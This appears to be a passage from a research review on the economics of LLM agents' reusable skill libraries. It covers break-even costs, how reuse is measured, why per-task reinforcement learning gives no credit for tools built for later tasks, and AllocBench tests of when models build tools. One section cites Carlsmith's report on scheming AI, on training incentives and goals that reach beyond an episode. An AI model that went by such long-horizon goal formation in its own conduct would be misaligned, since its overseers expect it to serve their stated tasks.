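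Yet the packages raised Gemini's success rate the most, from 68% to 91%, while Sonnet 5's rose from 77% to 93%. If each success is valued at the average cost of getting one from the original code, Gemini breaks even after about 26 rounds instead of 77, and Sonnet 5 after about 7 instead of 13. For tasks where a wrong answer has serious consequences, the improvement in accuracy may justify the tool well before the savings in fees do.

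The number of reuses needed probably depends most on how similar the tasks are. Reuse is easiest when an agent repeats the task that produced the skill, and the counts from EvoClawBench, MUSE-Autoskill and ReproBridge all come from repeated tasks. Those counts would apply to a company that receives the same report every Monday, but they don't show how soon a skill pays for itself on tasks that are merely related.

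Hu and colleagues tested rules drawn from earlier attempts on two sets of new tasks, using four combinations of agent and model. The rules clearly lowered fees in three of the eight settings, by 9% to 22%. But producing the rules had cost between $4 and $38 per combination, because a model had to read hundreds of earlier attempts. After the researchers spread this cost over the 300 new tasks, only one clear saving remained, of just under 10%, and the cheapest combination became clearly more expensive on both sets. The rules behind the remaining saving had cost only $5.86, so they needed about 60 tasks to pay for themselves.

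In the setting with the 22% saving, for example, the rules saved about 14 cents per task, but making them had cost $37.59, or 12.5 cents for each of the 300 tasks. The net saving was under 3%, too small to distinguish from chance. At that rate, the rules would need about 260 tasks to pay for themselves. On the other, harder set of tasks, they saved less, and the same agent would need about 570. A busy software company might run that many in an ordinary week. Hu and colleagues calculate that over 3,000 tasks, the cost of making the rules would fall below 2% of the original fees.

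The researchers also wrote seven general principles themselves, which lowered fees by as much as 42%. They counted only model fees and so recorded no cost for writing the principles, but an employer would also have to count wages.

The last large difference is whether the count includes failed builds. MUSE-Autoskill's count covers only the 47 tasks for which the agent produced a usable skill. It excludes whatever the agent spent on the other 28 tasks, where it produced no usable skill.

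Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) show in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* how much failed attempts can add to the cost of a skill. They had Claude Code write programs for a simulated two-armed robot, for jobs such as moving a can or stacking bowls. Five of the seven finished skills came from first drafts that already met the targets, and these cost between $4.29 and $8.22 each. Thirteen other attempts produced no skill that passed the final tests. Including those attempts raised the average cost to $55 per skill.

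The finished skills are cheap to run. The three that Bai and colleagues tested for reuse succeeded in 148 of 150 runs with no model, and in 147 of 150 with a small model choosing the steps for less than a tenth of a cent per run. But they did not measure what the same jobs would cost with a large model in control throughout, so they report no break-even count. They cite another robot system that spends an average of $5.73 per run with a large model in control. At that price, a skill that cost $8.22 would pay for itself in two runs, and one that cost $55 would need ten. The other system performs different jobs, so this is only a rough guide.

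## How can we tell whether a library is being reused?

Checking whether a tool has reached its break-even point requires counting how often it is used. Many papers on skill libraries don't count uses. They report that an agent with a library solved more tasks than one without, and attribute the difference to the library. This is risky because the two agents often differ in other ways. The one with the library may also make more attempts at each task, take a majority vote among its answers, or correct its mistakes.

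Any of these can raise accuracy without a library. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the majority of fifteen attempts is right about 79% of the time. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. But comparing fifteen attempts with a library against one attempt without it can't separate the effect of the library from the effect of voting.

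### Two mathematics libraries with almost no reuse

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, looked for reuse directly, by searching the solutions that two systems had written.

LEGO-Prover turns proofs written in English into proofs that the program Isabelle can check. Its prover attempts problems using a library of lemmas, which are small proved statements used as steps in larger proofs. Its evolver works alongside the prover, proving new lemmas and revising old ones. Wang, Xin and colleagues (2024) reported in *LEGO-Prover* that the system added over 20,000 lemmas to its library and raised the best pass rate on the test problems of miniF2F, a set of competition-level problems, from 45.5% to 50.0%. In their own ablation, the new lemmas accounted for a gain of 4.9%.

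The logs that Wang, Xin and colleagues released cover the final, successful attempt at each problem the system solved. In those attempts, the prover received only 1,233 lemmas, about 6% of the library. It copied only one of them word for word into a second solution. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also searched for the lemmas' names alone, in case the prover had reworded the contents. Six names appeared in two solutions, and none appeared in three.

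The lemmas might still have helped indirectly, for example as models for new proofs. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each problem its own library, so that nothing could pass between problems. This version solved only one problem fewer than the original, but the test covered just 12 problems. They suspected that LEGO-Prover's gains came from self-correction, since the evolver keeps retrying lemmas the prover failed to prove.

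The other system, TroVE, answers word problems by writing Python. Zhiruo Wang, Graham Neubig and Daniel Fried designed it in 2024 to write fifteen programs for each question and return the most common answer. Five don't use the library, five add a new helper function, and five call a stored one. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran TroVE again on 3,201 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Its libraries ended with 15 functions in total, and those for four of the seven subjects were empty. Correct solutions reused stored functions three times, a test for prime numbers twice and a test for perfect squares once.

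They then replaced the five programs that call stored functions with more of the other two kinds, keeping the total at fifteen. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tried, and two of the increases were statistically significant. In number theory, it rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. It fell slightly in geometry, where the library contained only lines that load standard Python packages.

None of this proves that the two systems can't reuse tools. After looking through MATH by hand, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that its questions are too varied, and that Python's standard packages already cover what they have in common. An agent with a working function for cleaning sales files would also show no reuse if it never received another sales file. The developers of the two systems don't seem to have published a reply, although the 2024 paper thanks Zhiruo Wang for conversations that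 helped shape it. The paper also calls the original claims sensible, but says that the ablations behind them removed too much at once.

### Giving both sides the same budget

*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell et al., 2025) attributes TroVE's advantage over plain prompting to its extra attempts at each question. The original TroVE paper had reported 20% for TroVE and 12% for plain prompting, but plain prompting scored 24% when it also got fifteen attempts per question.

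Sesterhenn and colleagues also fixed an error that had lowered TroVE's score. Its code picked a winner from each group of five programs and then chose among the three winners. Replacing this with a single vote over all fifteen programs raised the score from 22% in their reproduction to 25%. That put TroVE one point ahead, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

*LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, the simpler system that served as its original baseline. Each LEGO-Prover attempt used roughly 6 to 14 times as much computation, partly because of the evolver, which the original comparison had not counted. On an equal budget with GPT-4o-mini, LEGO-Prover solved 17.5% of the test problems and Draft-Sketch-Prove solved 35.9%. With GPT-4o, on a fifth of the problems, the two performed about equally.

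The same paper tested for "soft" reuse, in which the prover adapts a lemma instead of copying it. Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, a longer study that followed, write the score for a lemma $L$ and a proof $P$ as:

$$\text{soft use}(L, P) = \frac{|\text{LCS}(L, P)|}{|L|}$$

LCS is the longest sequence of words that occurs in both the lemma and the proof in the same order, with gaps allowed. If 45 of a lemma's 50 words appear in order in the proof, the lemma scores 0.9, whatever else the proof contains. A lemma counts as softly reused if it scores above a chosen threshold in the proofs of two different problems.

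The prover clearly used its lemmas. It copied one, about a product of sums of powers, almost whole, with a score of 0.96. But that lemma is so specialized that it is hard to imagine another problem that needs it, and most of the library seems to have been like this. Soft reuse was close to zero at a threshold of 0.7. As the threshold rose, soft reuse reached zero while 30% to 40% of the solved problems still showed soft use of some lemma. The score can't detect a proof that borrows an idea in different words, so the 2026 study also used embeddings to compare the meanings of lemmas and proofs. A typical lemma was much closer in meaning to one proof than to any other.

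With one model, Llama 3.1, LEGO-Prover stayed ahead of Draft-Sketch-Prove even on an equal budget. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore repeated the test with separate libraries on the full test set. LEGO-Prover solved 30.9% of problems when problems could not share lemmas and 29.0% when they could, so its lead did not come from reuse across problems.

They raise the same doubt about Voyager and DynaSaur. Voyager's comparisons counted rounds of prompting and DynaSaur's allowed every system 20 steps, but a round or a step may take more computation in a system that also has to read and maintain a library. The DynaSaur paper had itself reported little direct reuse.

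### Frequent reuse with no gain in scores

TroVE reused its functions thousands of times when given more suitable tasks. On TabMWP, a set of questions about small tables, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that correct solutions by Llama 3.1 called one function, which adds up a column, 2,326 times over three runs. Yet TroVE answered 57.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 64.1% for plain prompting with a similar amount of computation. A function that adds up a column saves the model very little work, since it can write the same line itself.

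Stronger models write more substantial tools, but a Microsoft study from September 2026 found no clear gain in scores there either. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, gave office work to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 through five interfaces:

- a fixed catalogue of functions that the researchers or the benchmark supplied
- a shell, where the agent types commands and can run any program
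- the shell and the catalogue together
- the shell and a folder that lasts from one task to the next, with a prompt encouraging the agent to store reusable tools there
- programs that can act only through the catalogue

The tests used 174 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company, and 480 from APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The table compares results with the shell alone to results with both the shell and the folder.

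| Tasks | Model | Tools created | Used in a later task | Cost per task, shell alone | Cost per task, with stored tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Opus 4.8 | 21 | 12 (57%) | $0.37 | $0.35 |
| Software company | GPT-5.5 | 12 | 6 (50%) | $0.56 | $0.61 |
| Banking, consulting, law | Opus 4.8 | 32 | 14 (44%) | $0.48 | $0.50 |
| Banking, consulting, law | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 (100%) | $0.40 | $0.44 |

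Agents did reuse the stored tools. They ran the most popular kind, a script that extracts text from documents, in 254 of the 960 runs on the professional tasks. But average scores with stored tools were 1.6 points lower than with the shell alone at the software company and 0.2 points lower on the professional tasks. Both differences could be due to chance (the 95% intervals are −3.6 to +0.3 and −2.4 to +2.0), but the intervals make a large benefit unlikely. Costs fell slightly in one case out of four and rose in the others.

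The shell made a much bigger difference than the stored tools. On its own, it scored 22 to 25 points higher than the catalogue at the software company and 5 to 7 points higher on the professional tasks. The stored tools may have added so little because an agent with a shell can already rewrite a short script whenever it needs one. Reuse also introduced some errors. On the professional tasks, 80% of GPT-5.5's calls to its stored tools succeeded, compared with 86% of its fresh commands, mostly because the tools rejected the inputs it gave them.

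### Tasks with repetition built in

A benchmark can also fail to show a benefit because its tasks have too little in common. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) contains 126 tasks built around repeated work. A task might ask for the same analysis of three to five code repositories, with several tool calls for each. The agent can save a sequence of calls as a function and run it on the next repository. The software checks the code before storing it and rejects functions whose output is mostly blank or unknown.

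With saved skills, GPT-5.2 used 79% fewer tokens per task, down from 1.23 million to 0.26 million, and its success rate rose from 87% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 71% fewer tokens, while MiniMax M2.1, which was already efficient, used only 11% fewer. Across eight models, agents used each saved skill an average of 3.2 to 4.8 times. Because token use fell so far, more computation probably doesn't explain the higher success rates, although the token averages cover only tasks that the agent solved both with and without skills.

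But much of the repetition is inside a single task. By the fifth repository, a function written for the first can have saved as much work as it took to write. The task hasn't ended by then, so an agent would have a reason to write the function even if each task were scored separately. SkillCraft's transfer test is better evidence about investment for later tasks. Chen and colleagues took the skills that an agent had written on easy tasks and supplied them, unchanged, for harder tasks of the same type. Claude used 19% fewer tokens on the hard tasks and Gemini 3 Pro 41% fewer, and Gemini solved 19 of 21 instead of 16. These savings don't count the tokens used to write the skills, and the hard tasks were larger versions of the easy ones.

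The quality of the library mattered as well as the similarity of the tasks. On eight hard tasks, skills written by Claude cut token use by 54% to 81% for each of four models. With skills written by MiniMax, token use ranged from 18% lower to 48% higher. Letting skills call other skills lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 90% to 79%, because an error in one function spread to everything that relied on it.

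### What to count, and what to compare it with

A sound test has to show that the agent reuses its tools and that the reuse helps. For the first part, *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) defines a tool reuse rate:

$$\text{TRR@}k = \frac{\text{number of tools reused at least } k \text{ times}}{\text{number of tools in the library}}$$

Suppose an agent has ten functions for sales files and makes 100 calls to them on later files. One function gets 90 calls, another 8 and a third 2, and the other seven get none. TRR@1 is 30%, TRR@5 is 20% and TRR@10 is 10%. None of these figures alone shows how much each function is used. The Microsoft study's percentages have the same weakness, because they count a tool the same whether one later task used it or 254 did.

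*Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) measures how widely reuse is spread as one minus the share of calls that go to the top 10% of tools. For example, if those tools receive 90% of calls, the score is 0.1. This measure is unreliable for very small libraries. The paper also tracks each tool's lineage so that a modified copy counts as reuse of the original, which a search for exact matches would miss. *Skill-Pro* (2026) separately measures the share of stored items that agents use on tasks other than the ones they came from and the share that a different model uses.

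A high reuse rate isn't always good. Deleting every rarely used tool would raise the rate without making the library more useful. When an agent moves to a new scientific field, *Beyond Static Tools* generally treats a low reuse rate for old tools as better, since many of them won't fit. Counting reuse only in correct solutions, as Berlot-Attwell and colleagues did, is safer because reuse in wrong answers can't explain a gain in accuracy. This count misses tools that caused failures, so reuse in failed tasks should be counted separately.

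The tool may have contributed nothing to a correct solution. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents pools of written skills that included the one meant for the task. As the pool grew from 5 skills to 100, the precision of the agents' choices fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but their success rate stayed stable. Opening the right skill didn't guarantee success, and agents often succeeded without it.

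The second part of the test therefore needs a comparison in which only the library changes. The simplest way is to run the same agent with an empty library, keeping the instructions and the amount of computation the same. The instructions have to match because they can have effects of their own, as the empty skill in EvoClawBench did. SAGE, a training method described in a later section, includes a test of this kind.

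In *Tool-Creating LLM Agents Gain Little from Keeping Their Tools*, Suppa and Kopčan (2026) make a stricter comparison, using an agent that writes a tool for each task and then throws it away. This separates the benefit of keeping tools from the benefit of writing them. In ten comparisons, on programming tasks and airline customer service, keeping the tools changed scores by a median of +0.4 points, with a range from −9.5 to +6.0. On the airline tasks, agents that made and discarded tools beat direct answering by 18 points. Suppa and Kopčan traced 10 of those points to the software around the model, 6 to an instruction to use the available tools, and only 2 to making new ones. With just 50 airline tasks, they could easily have missed small effects. The comparison should also measure cost, because a library could halve it without changing accuracy.

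The library should be finished before the test tasks are revealed. Otherwise the agent may write a tool just for the test, as agents do in SkillsBench when they write a skill after seeing the task. SkillGenBench, which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, has a setting that prevents this. A model reads a code repository or a set of documents and writes a library before the held-out tasks are revealed. The same agent attempts the tasks whichever model wrote the skills, so differences in the results come from the library.

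Across SkillGenBench's 187 tasks, five methods of writing skills did little better than no skills. They averaged 10.8% to 14.4% on tasks about code repositories, against 13.8% without skills, and 21.4% to 25.0% on tasks about documents, against 23.4%. Individual results are uncertain by about 5 points either way. Libraries written in advance sometimes did worse than no library. However, a fixed library puts an agent at a disadvantage if it would have repaired its tools after the first few failures.

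The comparison should also include the cost of building the library. AgentOptimizer, the third system in the 2026 study, improves a set of functions on practice problems before the test. It did reuse those functions, but with GPT-4o on geometry problems, it scored 64.2% for $11.22, while a plain agent scored 66.3% for $1.28. Even excluding the cost of practice, reading the library typically made each answer 17% to 40% more expensive.

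The number of test tasks in a benchmark is usually arbitrary, so researchers should report the resources used to build a library separately from the resources it saves per task. A user with a different number of tasks can then work out whether the library would save more than it took to build.

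## What does training reward when each task is scored alone?

An agent may get no extra reward in training for building a library, even if the library saves far more work than it took to build. The extra reward depends on how much weight training gives to later tasks.

Let $r_i$ be the reward for task $i$. The return is the total that training credits to the agent's behaviour during that task, and it can include later rewards at reduced weight:

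$$G_i = r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \cdots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the cross-task discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. At 0.5, the next task counts half as much as the current one, and the task after that a quarter as much. *SkillRise* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a factor of 0.6 over sequences of three related tasks, but gives credit for later tasks only to the step in which the agent revises its skills. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to maintain a library and rewards it partly for the average success on all tasks after the first, so those tasks count equally.

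Both methods depart from the usual practice, which, as Lu and colleagues note, treats each task as an independent episode. That is the case $\gamma = 0$, where $G_i$ is simply $r_i$. To see what this leaves out, let $L_i$ be the library at the start of task $i$ and $a_i$ everything the agent does during the task:

$$r_i = R(a_i, L_i), \qquad L_{i+1} = U(L_i, a_i)$$

$R$ scores the task and $U$ updates the library. The agent's behaviour affects the current reward directly, but it affects later rewards only through the library it leaves behind. The starting library is an input to the task, like the sales file. With $\gamma = 0$, later rewards have no weight, so the contents of $L_{i+1}$ do not affect the return.

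### How much later tasks have to count

Suppose the reward falls by a fixed amount for every token the agent uses. As before, the function for cleaning sales files takes 30,000 tokens to build and saves 15,000 per use, so it breaks even after two uses. The agent has one file now, and each later task needs the function with probability $p$. Weighted by the discount factor, the expected number of uses is $1 + p\gamma + p\gamma^2 + \cdots$. Building therefore pays when

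$$1 + \frac{p\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 2, \quad \text{or} \quad \gamma > \frac{1}{1+p}$$

If half of all later tasks need the function, $\gamma$ has to be above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, the weights on all later tasks add up to 2, so a one-in-two chance of use gives one expected use on top of the current one. The threshold drops to 1/2 if every later task needs the function and rises to about 0.95 if only one in twenty does. With failed builds, searching and upkeep included, the function needed five uses instead of two, which would raise the threshold for $p = 0.5$ to 8/9.

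At $\gamma = 0$, the left side of the first inequality is 1 for any $p$, so the agent has no incentive to build the function even if the user has promised ten more files.

A short training sequence also limits the credit a tool can receive. With three tasks and a discount factor of 0.6, the two later tasks have a combined weight of 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96. Even if both needed the cleaning function, its weighted number of uses would be 1.96, just below the required two. Lu and colleagues reward success rather than saved tokens, so this calculation doesn't predict how SkillRise would behave, but it shows that a short sequence covers only a small part of the time a tool is in use.

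### Rewarding success only

The simplest reward for a coding agent depends only on the final result. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), agents repair software, and a patch earns 1 before any penalties if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Some tests check that the patch fixes the fault, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else. If both pass, a patch containing a well-designed general function earns the same 1 as one that changes only the faulty line.

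Suppose GRPO compares eight attempts at the sales file. Four write the general function, four correct the file by hand, and three attempts of each kind succeed. The mean reward is 0.75, so each success has an advantage of 0.25 and each failure one of −0.75. The advantages add up to zero for each method, so training neither encourages nor discourages writing the function. One method may do better by luck in a single group, but such differences should roughly cancel over many groups.

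This balance holds only if building a reusable tool has no effect on the chance of success. Testing a general function may help by revealing a mistake in the current file, but the extra work may also make the agent run out of context, turns or time. In *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, an attempt that solves the task but reaches a limit on context, tokens per turn, turns or time earns a reward of only 0.5.

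### Penalising length or cost

A penalty on length turns this indifference into a reason not to build. *FrogNano* gives a completed, successful attempt the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} 1, & n \le N \\ 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N), & n > N \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens the agent writes, including its reasoning and its calls to tools, $N$ is a free allowance, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Correcting the first sales file by hand takes 20,000 tokens, and building and using the function takes 35,000. If the allowance is 20,000 or less, the attempt that builds earns less by $\alpha \ln(35{,}000/20{,}000)$, or about $0.56\alpha$. The size of this gap has nothing to do with how many branches will send files next week. A function that ten branches need costs the agent as much reward as one that nobody will use again.

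Before applying the penalty, FrogNano's training discards any group in which all the attempts succeeded or all failed. If every attempt produces a clean sales file, for example, the agent learns nothing from that task. The pressure against building therefore comes only from tasks that some attempts complete and others fail.

Extra tokens also add less to the penalty as tasks get longer. On a task that already takes 200,000 tokens, another 15,000 would add about $0.07\alpha$, an eighth as much as on the sales file. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the code editor company's own coding model, describes a penalty with a similar flattening curve. That penalty counts tokens for thinking, tool calls and tool outputs, as well as the number of calls and turns. Cursor chose the curve because people notice extra effort more on an easy request than on one that takes hundreds of steps.

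Some penalties can fall on the turn in which an agent builds a tool. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, a response of more than 2,048 tokens incurs the full length penalty, and certain failed commands incur another. Together, these penalties can lower the advantage of every token in that turn by up to 0.25. An agent that writes a long function in one response and then gets an error when running it could therefore lose reward for those steps, even if the attempt succeeds.

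### Tools that help with the current task

Per-task scoring does reward some tools. Suppose the agent can fix this sales file with a short script that works on no other file, using 10,000 tokens in total.

| Method | Tokens for the first file | Tokens for ten files |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting by hand | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| A new script for each file | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| One general function | 35,000 | 80,000 |

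If using tokens lowers the reward, training on single files favours the script. The general function gets the lowest reward on the first file, although it uses the fewest tokens over ten. The script also makes the function harder to justify, because the function saves only 5,000 tokens per use compared with the script and needs six uses to break even. With $p = 0.5$, the discount factor would have to be above 10/11, or about 0.91, to favour the function.

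When each task is scored alone, training can teach an agent to write code readily without teaching it to write code for later use. It rewards general code only as far as the current task requires it. If a file contains dates in five formats, the script has to handle all five, but handling a sixth adds no reward. A developer could change this by checking the agent's code on several files the agent hasn't seen. Handling other formats would then be part of the current task.

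### Keeping the library during training

Under ordinary GRPO, letting the library persist from one training task to the next doesn't supply the missing credit, even though a function written for the first file is then available for the second. In the standard arrangement, as *ReSkill* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes it, all the attempts in a group share the same task, model and fixed set of skills. They differ only in the choices the model happens to make.

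Let $s_j$ be the reward that attempt $j$ would have earned without the library, $\mu_s$ the group's mean of those rewards, and $b$ the amount that the library adds to every attempt. The advantage is then

$$A_j = (s_j + b) - (\mu_s + b) = s_j - \mu_s$$

When attempts at the same task are scored against each other, any benefit the library gives all of them cancels out. If all eight attempts at the second file find and use the function, each saves 15,000 tokens, so none scores better than the others for it. If only success counts, a library that makes every attempt succeed can even stop the agent learning from a task, because every attempt gets the same score.

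Even without this cancellation, training would credit the wrong text. An update on the second file changes the probability of what the agent wrote while working on that file. But the agent wrote the function while working on the first file, and training has already scored that attempt. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, describes the same pattern more generally. Some common algorithms reinforce actions that raise the reward within an episode, but not the earlier behaviour that led to a favourable starting point.

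The benefit of a stored function cancels out fully only when every attempt gains equally from it. If four attempts call the function and four correct the file by hand, a token penalty leaves the four that call it with higher rewards. Per-task training with a lasting library can therefore teach an agent to use stored tools without rewarding it for adding any.

He and colleagues measure the library's effect by running some attempts in a group with the old version and others with a proposed new one. Their system then keeps the version that leads to more success. This improves the choice of library, but in the main experiments the agent in training got no credit for writing good skills, because a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the proposals.

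### Where the pressure of training ends

Training pressure may extend past the end of a task even if each task is called an episode. Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". An intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that ends with a reward, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the span over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training ran from January to July, that span could be at most six months, because later events couldn't have influenced the updates, but it could also be much shorter.

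In one of Carlsmith's examples, an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. Writing a reusable function is a similar choice, because the agent does the work during one task and the benefit comes in later ones. Agents trained with basic policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, learn to take the 1 point. For these agents, the intuitive episode and the incentivized episode are both one day. But Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that some supposedly myopic learners learn to cooperate with their later selves, so the length of the incentivized episode depends on the details of the algorithm.

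Developers can also favour behaviour that helps beyond a single task when they choose which version of a model to keep. While training SAGE, Wang and colleagues tested the model every five steps and kept the version with the best combined score on single tasks and on whole sets of three related tasks. SAGE's training already rewards skills that help a later task, but a developer who trained on single tasks and then chose a version this way would still favour models that leave useful tools behind. Carlsmith expects this selection to have a much weaker effect than the training updates.

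Users may see yet another boundary between tasks. A company that sends in a file every Monday sees a new task each week, while the developer may have trained the agent on ten such files as one episode. Composer 2 may fill its context window several times during a single request, and each time it writes a summary for the next window. Cursor applies the final reward to everything the model wrote during the request, including the summaries, so a summary that preserves an important detail gets credit for a success several windows later. A function saved in an early window could get credit in the same way if the agent used it before the task ended.

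The span is harder to determine when training continues after release. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes converting users' interactions with the model into rewards and producing a new version about every five hours. Suppose a user complains on Tuesday about a function the model wrote on Monday. Training would reach beyond Monday's task only if the developer counted the complaint against Monday's work and not just against Tuesday's conversation.

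A developer can also reward future usefulness before anyone has observed it. Carlsmith gives the example of immediately rewarding a model for actions that seem likely to raise a company's profits in the long run. For an agent that writes code, a reviewer could add points for a function that looks reusable. $\gamma$ would still be 0, but $r_i$ would include a guess about later tasks. Cursor's reward for Composer 2 covers some qualities of this kind, since it depends on software engineering principles as well as correctness. But it also favours succinct code, which may discourage functions written for use in other files.

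### Why longer tasks lose less

Per-task scoring misses less of a tool's value when the tool is useful more often within one task. An example with nine sales files, leaving out one-off scripts, assumes that the agent minimises tokens within each task and keeps nothing afterwards, because storing a function brings no reward.

| How the files arrive | Cheapest method within each task | Tokens for all nine files | Excess over building once |
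|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tasks of one file | Correct by hand | 180,000 | 105,000 |
| Three tasks of three files | Write the function again each time | 135,000 | 60,000 |
| One task of nine files | Write the function once | 75,000 | 0 |

With three files per task, the function saves more tokens within the task than it takes to write, so the agent has a reason to write it. The agent still has no reason to store the function or describe it clearly for later use. If the software saved every function automatically, as DynaSaur does, and the agent could find and rerun them, it would also save much of the remaining 60,000 tokens.

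Agents now often work on software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and these leave far more room to reuse a tool within the task than a single spreadsheet does. The missing incentive therefore matters mostly for tools that an agent needs only once or twice per task but in many tasks, and for tools it writes near the end of a long task. Longer tasks also make it harder to reward a good function, because basic GRPO can't isolate its contribution from that of hundreds of other steps.

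### Habits and instructions

Models may write general tools whatever the reward, out of habits learned from human code, and some seem to overapply those habits. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to add abstractions and flexibility that nobody requested, and suggests telling them not to create helpers for one-time operations or design for hypothetical future needs. An agent that aimed only to finish the current task with as little work as possible wouldn't need that instruction. However, the flexibility these models add won't necessarily be useful in later tasks.

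Instructions can discourage or encourage writing code for reuse. For users who don't want extra files, Anthropic suggests prompting the model to delete its temporary scripts at the end of a task. For work that spans several context windows, it recommends having Claude write setup scripts early to avoid repeating the same steps. SAGE goes further by prompting the model to write abstract, reusable functions with generic names and with parameters in place of fixed values such as a particular email address.

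A model can also keep a habit that later training doesn't reward. Wang and colleagues trained a model on examples in which Claude wrote functions and then called them, then trained it further with per-task GRPO and an empty library. The resulting agent wrote an average of 1,284 tokens per task, compared with 3,613 for an agent trained with GRPO but without the examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that patterns from the examples still constrained the first agent. However, token counts can't show whether its functions were general enough to reuse.

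The derivation for $\gamma = 0$ proves that the return contains no reward for what a tool does after the task ends, but it doesn't determine how often a trained model will build tools. If only success counts, training exerts no steady pressure against a habit of writing general functions, and the habit may last. If length reduces reward, training pushes against the habit wherever it lowers the reward for the current task, but the effect depends on how strong the habit was and how long training continues. Carlsmith makes a similar point about goals. A model rewarded for collecting coins within ten minutes could still come to want coins for all time, because training never directly penalised it for caring about what happens later.

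To explain behaviour they observed in AllocBench, Wang and Xu conjecture that training on unrelated coding problems, each with its own reward and often with a length penalty, makes models concentrate on the current problem. But the models they tested tended to build too soon, spending a limited allowance of tools on problems that might not recur. A model that never learned to invest for later tasks could build too soon or too little, so the missing incentive alone doesn't predict which. Outsiders also can't easily check the conjecture, because OpenAI and Anthropic have said that they use reinforcement learning on coding problems but haven't disclosed their exact methods.

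## Do current models build tools when it would pay?

Current models readily write tools when a prompt suggests it, but they are poor at judging which ones they will use again. In some tests that allow only a few tools, they use up the limit on the first problems they meet. In others, they work through a whole problem by hand without building the tool that would have made it easier.

### Sixty problems and three tools

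Wang and Xu designed AllocBench to test how agents decide whether a problem is worth writing a tool for. An agent receives 60 numerical problems, one at a time, from eight families. In one family, the agent has to work out who remains when people in a circle drop out at regular intervals. In another, it has to find a number from its remainders. A single script can solve every problem in a family, but each problem has new numbers and a new cover story, so the agent has to recognize the family from the calculation.

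The agent can make only three tools per stream of 60 problems. It earns a point for every problem from a family it has a tool for, including the one that prompted it to make the tool. Three common families supply about 85% of the problems, and each appears roughly 13 to 23 times. The other five appear one to six times each. The agent knows there are eight families but not which ones are common. Wang and Xu generated 24 streams, each with a rare family among the first three problems, so an agent that builds a tool for every new family always uses at least one of its three on a rare family.

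Skipping the first problem from a family loses one point. Using up a tool on a rare family loses about 15, because one of the common families then has no tool. The first problem in a random stream has a 15% chance of coming from a rare family, so building at once loses an expected 0.15 × 15 = 2.25 points. When a family appears for the second time, the chance that it is rare has typically fallen to about 5%. Waiting until then loses one point for the skipped problem and an expected 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 points for the risk that the family is rare, or about 1.75 in total. The advantage of waiting is much larger in the test streams, because a rare family appears early in them. In Wang and Xu's calculations, an agent that waits for a second appearance scores 43.0 points per stream, and one that builds at first sight scores 34.6.

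As in the ski-rental problem, the agent gives up a little now to learn about future demand. But the models didn't know the proportions behind these figures. For an agent that considers every mix of frequencies equally likely, waiting would be worth 37.0 points and building at first sight 36.7. Building at first sight is not an obvious mistake given what the models knew. A more revealing test is whether a model makes the same choice when the same streams look different.

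### The same choice with balls and with scripts

Wang and Xu presented the streams in four ways:

- **Balls.** The model sees coloured balls and keeps or passes each one. Keeping a ball also collects every later ball of that colour.
- **Claims.** The model sees the numerical problems and claims or skips each family, without writing code.
- **Unchecked code.** To claim a family, the model has to write a function for it. The score doesn't depend on whether the function works, but the model doesn't know that.
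- **Working scripts.** The model writes scripts and runs them on later problems. It can also try to answer a problem by hand.

The table shows the percentage of each model's commitments (balls kept, families claimed or scripts written) made when a colour or family first appeared.

| Model | Balls | Claims | Unchecked code | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 33 | 99 | 100 |
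| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 0 | 92 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15 | 29 | 85 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 0 | 39 | 100 |

Every model usually waited for a colour to come up again in the version with balls, but hardly ever waited when claims required working scripts. These gaps are too large to be explained by chance, since even the least certain one, for GPT-5.4-mini, has a 95% interval of 58 to 86 points. Three of the models stopped waiting as soon as a claim required code, while GPT-5.6 Sol still waited more often than not until the scripts had to work. Trouble recognizing the families doesn't explain the change either, since Opus and Sol never claimed a family at first sight when they faced the same problems in the claims version.

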